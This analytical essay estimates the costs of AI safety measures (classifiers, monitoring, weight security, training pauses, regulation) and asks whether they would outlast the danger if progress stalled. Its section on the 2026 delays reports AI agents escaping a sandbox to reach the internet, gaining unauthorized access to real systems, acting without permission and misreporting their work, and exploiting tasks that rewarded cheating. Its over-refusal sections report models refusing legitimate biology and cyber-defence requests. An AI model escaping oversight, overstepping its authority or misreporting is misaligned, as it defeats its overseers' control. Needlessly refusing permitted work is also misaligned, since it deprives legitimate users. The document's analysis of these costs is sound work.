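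*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made the product nearly useless. The team then expanded its list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and chance could shift it by almost 0.2 points either way.

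A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that needs much less computing. A probe, a very simple detector, reads internal activity that the model produces anyway, so it can check every exchange with almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier for a second look. In a trial alongside the live product throughout December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. If that generation still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system would add about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

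For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the surcharge falls from $237 million to about $10 million. It would be a larger percentage of the cost of running a small, cheap model, because the second classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

Refusals fell by about a third on a like-for-like comparison, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Anthropic presents the drop as 87%, starting from 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.073% rate for the previous generation on production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed about eight and forty times as much computing. Anthropic seems to have accepted slightly more refusals in return for a filter that needs much less computing.

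No one has published the one-off cost of developing the filter. Twenty-nine Anthropic employees are named on the 2026 paper. If each spent three months on the filter, at an assumed $500,000 a year for salary and overheads, their work cost about $3.6 million. A company saving $227 million a year in computing would recover that in about a week.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If each refusal wastes ten minutes of a user's time, worth $10, users lose $5,000 in total, or half a cent per request.

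In a stall, the whole cost of the filters would be unneeded if the best models still gave no serious help with weapons, and none of it would be if they did. Sharma and colleagues expected such defenses to reduce the danger "once these risks become substantial", so in early 2025 Anthropic was building ahead of need. Whether the filters are needed matters much less when they use about 1% of computing than it did when they used 23.7%.

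### Over-refusal in specialist work

Averages over all traffic hide most of the over-refusal, because most refusals go to the few users who ask about toxins or malware. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved filter wrongly blocked 26% of a set of hard chemistry questions, though it barely affected ordinary traffic.

The same thing happens in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026), a preprint on screening genetic designs for danger, tested how three Claude models judged biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet 5 also refused more of the toxins, 82.8% compared with 76.4%, but the error ranges of those two figures overlap. Sonnet 5 therefore refused harmless work almost six times as often, possibly without providing any extra protection. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused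 almost nothing and also let the toxins through.

That comparison suggests that a good part of over-refusal comes from poor calibration, which developers could fix while keeping the safeguard. In a stall, they would have more time to fix it because the list of things worth refusing would stop growing. But they might have less reason to if the few biologists affected bring in little revenue.

The best evidence from working conditions concerns cybersecurity. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analyzed 2,390 requests that student teams sent to language models while defending live systems in an American college competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them came from people with a legitimate purpose. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% about analyzing malware, 18.9% about responding to an incident,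 and none about reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students had explained that they were defenders. Campbell works for Scale Labs, part of a company that sells AI testing and data, and students under time pressure may phrase things more crudely than professionals.

The counting rule excludes cyber refusals from the total, but they are worth measuring because they show most clearly how a filter on biology or chemistry might affect the people who work in those fields.

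### Restricted access to cyber features

A company can also restrict who can use a dangerous feature. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cyber work, followed later by members of Daybreak Blue, one tier of a program for vetted security organizations. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review a paused action and let it continue, but a task that a business runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

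Defenders without the right access tier lose much of the models' help. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures, which the site could not verify, for requests typical of people who search code for vulnerabilities. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model in the more restricted Daybreak Red tier, complied with 95%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI probably chose unusually sensitive requests for this test, because a refusal rate of 98.5% is far higher than Campbell's 12.2%. But if the figures are roughly right, Daybreak Blue adds very little on the tasks where defenders most need help.

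Hugging Face's responders ran into this problem during the July breach. Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, said in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that they had been unable to use frontier models, and that Daybreak Blue closes that gap. Based on OpenAI's figures, it may close only part of the gap.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security experts were moving from locked-down American models to open-weight ones, including some Chinese models. Nobody has counted how many have switched. When they leave, the American companies lose revenue and can no longer see how those users are using AI.

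### Monitoring, security and testing

Monitoring a company's own AI agents costs much more than filtering a chat service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, with large variation between workloads. The system starts with detectors that need little computing, like the probes described above, and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators that read an agent's reasoning and actions in full. If an alert points to a serious breach, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes.

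At 20%, monitoring $1 billion worth of computing costs $200 million a year. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI might eventually have to raise prices to cover this. Most of the spending would still be needed in a stall, since it guards against things agents have already done. The cost might also fall. Anthropic's filter became nearly thirty times cheaper in about a year, and engineers could keep making monitors cheaper while the monitored agents stayed the same.

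The cost of protecting model weights (the trained parameters) is harder to estimate. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old shared services. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had finished by early summer. At the same assumed $500,000 a year each, three months of the engineers' time would cost about $19 million, not counting the cost of putting new product features on hold.

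Much of this was ordinary commercial prudence. Of this, the total counts only protection against the most capable attackers, such as intelligence services, which goes beyond what most businesses buy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, cites Anthropic's goal of launching ambitious research projects on "unprecedented levels of security". Anthropic says such goals are not hard commitments, so nobody can yet say what reaching them would cost or whether the company will pay for it.

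A stall would at first make stealing a model more attractive. A stolen model normally falls behind within months, but one stolen after progress stopped would stay as good as any available.

Pre-release evaluation has the clearest costs. For the first filter, Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in bounties to outside testers who put in an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. The rate was low because the program paid for results, and most participants earned little or nothing. Testing of the 2026 version took about 1,736 hours, which would cost about $350,000 at the $200 an hour used earlier for compliance staff. Neither figure includes pay for the employees who ran the programs.

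Testing models safely became more expensive after the summer's incidents. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model probe its test environment for weaknesses before the real test, to confirm that every task is solvable, and to monitor each run as it happens.

If progress stalled, evaluations would mostly confirm that each new model could do no more than the last. Developers could shorten the tests if the rules allowed it, as the EU's Code of Practice already does in part.

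### The delays of 2026

The most visible costs of 2026 came from companies stopping work. Most of the stoppages involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The table lists five of them.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to the tasks and software it uses for RL | About a month | Flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, arriving faster than staff could vet them |
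| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Claude models' unauthorized access to real systems during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research agent that reached the internet from a supposedly offline environment |
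| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deceptive behavior, and acting beyond what users had authorized |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the August pause. But OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged that pausing RL was plausibly much more expensive than pausing cyber evaluations. Anthropic still released Claude Fable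 5.1, which had probably finished training some time before.

The September pause began when a monitoring system caught the agent. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Finding that flaw helped everyone who uses Brotli, so it belongs in B, the side benefits.

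The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* confirmed that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that frontier models now train without any internet access until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. This restriction is a recurring cost, and it may exceed the cost of the pause if models that never practice on the live web turn out worse at using it.

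OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the agent that escaped. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks but more inclined to carry on without permission and to misreport what it had done. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, and the work may feed into later versions of GPT-6 (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*), so the company has not lost everything it spent.

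The companies made nearly all of these decisions because of behavior they had already observed. A stall beginning the next day would not by itself have made any of them unnecessary. The August pause is a partial exception because it also rested on evidence that Astra might cross the Critical threshold, but a model OpenAI had trained already had the ability.

GPT-6.1 Astra also gives reason to doubt that triggered costs would fall toward zero in a stall. Companies would keep training new models to be cheaper, faster or more reliable, and a new model can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable. Delays caused by bad behavior could therefore continue for as long as companies keep retraining, even though capability thresholds should stop causing delays once capabilities stop growing.

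### What a month's delay costs

While a release waits, customers keep using the old product, so they lose only the improvement. The cost of a delay is therefore

cost = V × g × m,

where V is the monthly value of the product, g is the improvement the new model brings, as a fraction of that value, and m is the delay in months. For a product worth $1 billion a month, a month's delay costs $200 million if the new model is 20% better and $20 million if it is 2% better.

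At 20%, the two-week and 11-day pauses at OpenAI would have cost about $93 million and $73 million for a product of that size. These figures assume that each day without training delayed a release by a day, which is probably an overestimate because other work continued. They leave out the cost of idle chips and engineers, though companies can usually find other uses for both. If the replacement for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra comes three months later and the cancelled model would have been 5% better, the cancellation would cost $150 million. But a model that misreports its own work may not be 5% better for its users, so the loss could be close to zero.

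Delays also add up when progress is fast. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each adding $200 million a month in value, and a safeguard pushes every release back by a month. Over two years, the four delays cost $800 million. In a stall, each new model adds less value, so a company that keeps a slow approval process out of caution loses less than it would during rapid growth.

However, g measures value to customers, which can rise even if capabilities do not. If computing takes up 40% of a product's revenue, a new model that halves the computing bill saves 20% of revenue, and a month's delay again costs $200 million. A safeguard that delays every new model, even one that is only cheaper to run, would therefore remain expensive during a stall for as long as new models kept reducing computing bills this much.

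A delay can cost much more in markets where a small lead decides the sale. A company buying a coding assistant may choose whichever model ranks first that month, even if it leads by only 2%. If new customers worth 3% of the product's revenue choose in any given month, all of them go to a rival during the delay, and they stay there for two years, the delayed company loses $30 million a month for 24 months. That is $720 million, compared with the $20 million that the formula gives. If customers switch back as soon as the new model arrives, the loss is much smaller, but more customers may leave during the delay.

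So the formula can badly understate what a delay costs one company, even in a stall. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving onto different release schedules as both prepared for expected stock-market listings, when losing a customer may matter more than usual. But most of the $720 million would go to the rival, whose product would be almost as good. The combined loss to customers and companies stays near $20 million, unless the rival is less careful or its success matters for other reasons.

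This difference between private and shared costs helps explain why companies dislike pausing alone. Anthropic once committed to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the argument that one developer pausing while others continue may not make anyone safer. A rule that delayed all developers equally would prevent the lost sales but not the lost improvement. Anthropic now distinguishes one company's decision to slow down from pacing across the industry, and says it favors a verifiable system for industry-wide pacing.

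### When anyone can download an equal model

A filter on a closed model (one that users can reach only through the company's service) prevents misuse only by people who would not switch to another model. While closed models are ahead, that includes everyone who wants the newest abilities. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, a determined person can download it and remove its safeguards. The closed model's filter still uses as much computing and refuses as many harmless requests, but it prevents less harm.

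Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and deters 1,000 people from misusing a model, which is $10,000 per person deterred. If an equally capable open-weight model appears and 700 of those people use it instead, the filter deters only 300 people, at about $33,000 each.

While capabilities are growing, this loss is temporary because developers keep releasing closed models with abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. In a stall, open-weight models eventually catch up and the gap does not reopen. Epoch's Firefox experiment with an open-weight model suggests that the gap in cybersecurity is already narrow.

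The same ability may be available elsewhere but harder to use. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware or a rented service, and many people who misuse AI are careless or impatient and will use whatever is at hand. A company that hosts its model can also monitor how people use it. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, looks for patterns across several conversations, and investigates abuse after the fact. A model running on someone's own computer sends no records to its developer. Even if a filter stops few skilled attackers, the company may catch some of them because they used its service.

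This reply works better for casual misuse than for organized attackers, who can afford the hardware and have good reason to avoid being watched. It also weakens over time, as cheap hosting services spread and smaller models match today's largest ones. Some protection would remain, but probably too little to justify filters that refuse more than a third of a specialist's harmless requests.

An agent that escapes from a company's training environment does the same damage whatever open-weight models are available, so the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026 would keep their full value. But once anyone can download an equal model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, so spending on weight security beyond what the company needs for its own business no longer has a safety purpose.

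## Who pays if the rules outlast the danger?

The American frontier AI laws currently cover a handful of companies that can easily afford them. If AI progress stalled, the laws could reach more companies over time, including much smaller ones, because the legal thresholds are fixed numbers and the price of computing keeps falling.

### Cheaper computing and fixed thresholds

Suppose that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) draws on a forecast in which AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient every year. If chip prices stayed the same and other costs fell in step, the run would cost about $22 million after three years and $8 million after five. By 2031, companies that couldn't afford the run in 2026 could pay for it. Any that did would come under the law, even if their models were no more capable than the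 best models of 2026.

As computing prices fall, more companies could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the law applies, but some would stay below it. If larger runs no longer produce better models, a company can train with 9 × 10^25 operations and lose very little. Training methods also tend to become more efficient, so a newcomer might match the best existing models with far less than 10^26. The number of covered companies would probably rise in a stall, but more slowly than the fall in prices suggests.

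To forecast how many models will pass each threshold, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing used for AI. They expected it to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training computation between 2017 and 2023. They gave the forecast three quarters of the weight, which they admit is a subjective choice. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

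They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 notable models in Epoch's records. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically receive about 90% of the year's training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest receive about 9%. The largest model's share is hard to predict, so they drew it at random from between 5% and 50%. A program filled each size band with randomly chosen models until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges for 2028.

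| Training computation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 operations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

These figures count models, and one developer may release several a year. The real counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's ranges, but this is a weak test because the forecasters had fitted the method to data from the same years.

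So far the forecast for models at the 10^26 threshold looks too high. Epoch estimates there were three by May 2026, while the median forecast was seven by the end of 2025. Epoch may have missed some, or developers may have put more of their computing into experiments and serving customers than the forecasters expected.

The forecast also assumes that investment keeps growing. Even a version that gives more weight to the lower growth rate has computing growing about 3.7-fold a year, with 150 models above 10^25 and 64 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A stall that drove investors away would lower these counts further. The median forecast adds 17 models above 10^26 in 2026. If developers kept adding 17 a year rather than speeding up, the 2028 total would be roughly 58. If they trained no more models that large after 2026, it would stay at about 24.

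A threshold could also move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and it covered a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. In a stall, though, the largest run might stop growing, which would leave the threshold fixed. EU officials can raise thresholds without new legislation. In California, a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

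### The revenue test and smaller firms

Under the three American state laws, most newly covered models would create little work. A startup below the $500 million revenue threshold that trained a model with 10^26 operations for $8 million in 2031 would have to produce a short report and few other documents.

The $500 million revenue test counts more than what a company earns from AI, and more than a thousand American companies exceed it. Few banks or carmakers would consider training a large model of their own for $100 million, but some might for $8 million. Any that did would owe the full set of duties, even if AI were a small part of their business.

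The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models have no revenue test, and their threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower. On the same assumptions, a training run of that size costs $10 million today and would cost about $800,000 in five years, which many startups and some universities could afford. If meeting the duties cost $1 million a year, these developers would spend more on a year of compliance than on the training run. Nobody has measured what the duties cost a small developer, so the $1 million is only an illustration.

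A cost that is the same for every company takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A bill of $1 million a year is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, 0.2% at $500 million and 2% at $50 million. If the smallest of these companies keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the bill takes a fifth of that profit. The company then has to raise prices, accept the lower profit or leave the market, and each of these helps its larger competitors.

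In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman warns that rules can protect established companies from competition. He cites medieval guilds and laws that make hospitals prove a need before they expand. He is most worried about central licensing bodies, which could become gatekeepers, and he thinks technology giants' enthusiasm for regulation should raise suspicion. None of the three state laws requires a license, so any protection they give established companies is weaker than in his examples.

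If the rules protected large developers from even a little competition, customers could lose more than developers spend on compliance. If weaker competition kept prices 1% higher in a market worth $100 billion a year, customers would pay an extra $1 billion. Compliance for eight large developers would cost only about $10.6 million a year, using the earlier estimates of $320,000 each for paperwork and $1 million each for an audit. But the 1% is a made-up figure. A stall would also push prices down, because open-weight models would catch up and give customers a cheap alternative to the incumbents.

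### App developers after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how fixed regulatory costs affect the number of firms comes from other industries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required app developers to obtain consent for using personal data and to protect it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 left, and over the surrounding quarters the store lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

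The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so consumers lost little. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of consumer demand to estimate that the law would eventually cut the benefit people get from apps by about a third. This assumes the missing apps would have been as good, on average, as those that appeared.

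Janßen and colleagues' main difficulty was finding apps that GDPR didn't affect, because it applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer is based. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 38% to 50% for developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. They concluded that GDPR had affected developers everywhere. The exit rates could also be this similar if something other than GDPR had caused the exits.

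Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed a cause other than GDPR for the fall in the number of apps in Google's Play Store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no comparable drop. The number of apps in its store was flat in the second quarter of 2018 and fell by about 3% in the third. Part of the Play Store's decline came in late March and April 2018, before GDPR applied.

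This criticism badly weakens the figure for exits. It weakens the figure for new apps less, because new entries had also roughly halved on Apple's store by late 2018, and Google's clean-up cannot explain that. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Among apps on Google's store just before GDPR, 30% of those that asked for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 16% of the others. GDPR seems to have discouraged many small developers, but probably fewer than the headline numbers imply.

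Little of this applies to the companies that train frontier models now. An app may earn a few hundred dollars, so the cost of a day of legal advice can determine whether it is worth keeping. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run will not abandon it over $1.3 million a year in paperwork and audits. But after five years of falling prices, the same run would cost $8 million, and $1.3 million would be about 16% of that. Fixed costs could then deter some newcomers, mainly in Europe and among companies above the revenue test.

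The unpredictability of success may matter more for AI than for apps. AI has so few serious competitors that losing a single developer that would have done well could leave customers with noticeably less choice. Nobody can estimate how likely that is.

### French firms near fifty employees

A study of French labor law has a stronger design. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) asked whether firms innovate less to stay below 50 employees. They matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms, all of which had 10 to 100 employees at the start.

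The share of firms that hold patents rises almost steadily with size, but drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test using export markets. When foreign demand happened to rise for the products firms already sold, most patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms above the threshold innovating less, rather than from firms staying small. The dip below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the 5.7% depends on the model's assumptions about how firms invest and compete. The estimate was 5.4% in an earlier version of the paper.

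A developer that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold would bear a burden similar to that of the French rules. If it kept 10% of its revenue as profit, annual paperwork and an audit costing $1.32 million would take 2.6% of that profit. At $20 billion in revenue and the same margin, they would take 0.07%. The French rules cost more as a firm grows because the works council's budget rises with payroll. Most costs of the frontier laws don't rise with the firm's size, so they should discourage innovation near the threshold but hardly at all among the leaders.

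Companies are also unlikely to hold their revenue at $499 million to save $1.3 million. A developer that wanted to avoid the laws would find it much easier to keep its training runs just under 10^26 operations. If the French pattern repeats in AI, it will probably appear as a cluster of models just below a compute threshold.

The French rules reduced incremental patents but not more radical ones, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a large gain in return. In a stall, the remaining innovation would mostly be the incremental kind that the French rules discouraged, such as cheaper or more reliable versions of existing models. However, patents by small French firms are weak evidence about AI research.

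### Nuclear power and rules that stay

People who worry that safety rules accumulate usually cite American nuclear power. Federal regulators authorized no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and the plants that utilities finished in the 1980s cost far more than earlier ones. An agency takes the blame for an accident but rarely for a plant nobody built, so it has more reason to add rules than to remove them. Companies already in the market have paid to comply and may not want newcomers to get in for less.

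*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes the early regulation of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to fit those designs. Light water reactors went on to dominate the world market, though experts at the time did not think them the most promising for efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that AI rules must be easy to modify, since legislators cannot foresee which harms will matter.

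A similar lock-in could make a stall last longer. If test requirements were designed only for models that work like today's, a developer with a different approach, perhaps the one that would restart progress, would face extra costs. The state laws pose little of this risk because each company writes its own framework, but more detailed rules would pose more.

Researchers disagree about how much regulation adds to nuclear costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, a safety structure, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Labor productivity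 at recent plants was as little as one thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

Critics of regulation can reply that inspections and late design changes themselves cause heavy supervision and slow work, and the two are hard to separate in construction accounts. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some periods and places they fell. All of these countries regulate reactor safety, so the American increase must be partly due to how the United States regulates or builds. Slower growth in electricity demand also led utilities to cancel many orders in the 1970s, some before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

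So nuclear power is reasonable evidence that safety rules can pile up for decades, but much weaker evidence of what they cost. It also differs from a stall in AI because the danger never went away, and a reactor of 1990 could still melt down.

### AI rules that legislators and companies loosened

Some recent AI rules have been delayed or replaced before taking effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are 16 and 12 months later than planned. The same package also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and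 child sexual abuse material.

Companies have also loosened their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 10^26 threshold that Kumar and Manning studied came from a federal rule on exports of chips and models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, less than a month after Kumar and Manning published their forecast.

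Compliance costs and competition drove these changes, not any decline in the danger from AI, whose capabilities were rising throughout. If governments and companies drop rules under those conditions, they would presumably drop them faster once progress had visibly stopped. This is the best reason to expect that unneeded safeguards would not last for decades.

The examples are a limited guide to the frontier laws. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties concern everyday uses of AI and had not yet begun to apply, and Anthropic's pledge was voluntary. A government can easily postpone a duty that nobody has started to perform, but once companies have hired compliance staff and auditors have built a business on the work, some people's jobs depend on keeping the duty.

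The frontier laws may also last longer because they are cheap to comply with. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties would have affected thousands of businesses, many of which had reason to complain. The three state laws place their main duties on perhaps eight companies, for which $1.3 million a year is a trivial sum, and spare the small firms that would find it hardest to pay. In a stall, few people would gain much by lobbying for repeal. Each year that repeal was delayed would cost those eight companies about $10.6 million in total. If falling computing prices brought 16 more large companies under the full duties, the annual cost would reach about $32 million.

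## What could regulators and safety researchers be doing instead?

Repealing the frontier laws would save companies very little in compliance costs. Critics of these laws worry more about what regulators, legislators and researchers leave undone while they work on frontier models. Criminals already use AI to clone voices for fraud, hiring software can unfairly screen out some groups of applicants, and chatbots have drawn teenagers into conversations about suicide. If AI progress had stalled, preparing for more capable systems would do nothing for the people these harms affect. But dropping that work would help them only if someone moved its funding or staff to address these harms, and some of those resources are easier to move than others.

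### What the oversight bodies spend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded body that tests frontier models. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its budget at about £66 million a year. It also mentions £240 million granted in 2025, which is probably a total for several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the Treasury spreads that over three years, the budget will grow by about 60%. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams.

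The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Gates and Szakal (2026), who work at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, put the figure at $11 million in *NIST Budget Update*. The Trump administration has requested $28 million for 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is $88 million, or eight to nine times CAISI's budget, so the sixfold figure may rest on older numbers. The staff ratio suggests CAISI employs a few dozen people.

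The European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office in 2024, but only one of the office's five units is devoted to safety. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports alongside its main work on fires and earthquakes. New York's office, inside the Department of Financial Services, starts work in January 2027.

The table compares these bodies with three that deal with present harms. The figures for the last three are rounded and date from 2023 to 2025.

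| Body | Main work | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models | About £66 million, before the new money | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| US CAISI | Testing frontier models | $10–11 million | Probably a few dozen |
| EU AI Office | AI Act rules on general-purpose models, and wider AI policy | Part of the Commission's budget | About 140 planned |
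| California Justice Department, SB 53 work | Enforcing the frontier law | About $2 million | 8 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Fraud, privacy and competition | About $425 million | About 1,200 |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Discrimination at work | About $455 million | About 2,100 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | Under £100 million | About 1,000 |

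The FTC and the EEOC together spend about 80 times as much as CAISI, but only a small part of the fraud and workplace discrimination they handle involves AI.

### What the same money would buy

Suppose that half of CAISI's $11 million pays for work that a stall would make pointless, such as checking each new model for abilities that no model has. That $5.5 million would pay for 16 more people at the FTC, which spends about $354,000 per employee, and increase its staff by 1.3%. The same money would pay for 25 more people at the EEOC, which spends about $217,000 per employee.

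The EEOC reports that it won nearly $700 million for about 21,000 workers in fiscal 2024. If extra funding achieved as much per dollar as its existing budget, another $5.5 million would recover about $8.5 million for 250 people. The true figure could be lower because agencies tend to pursue their strongest cases first.

These amounts would grow with CAISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would write CAISI into law, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. His bill provides $20 million. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and a stall made half of it unnecessary, the wasted $50 million would pay for about 140 FTC employees, 12% of the agency's staff.

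The trade-off is already large in Britain, where half of AISI's £66 million is at least a third of what the Information Commissioner's Office spends.

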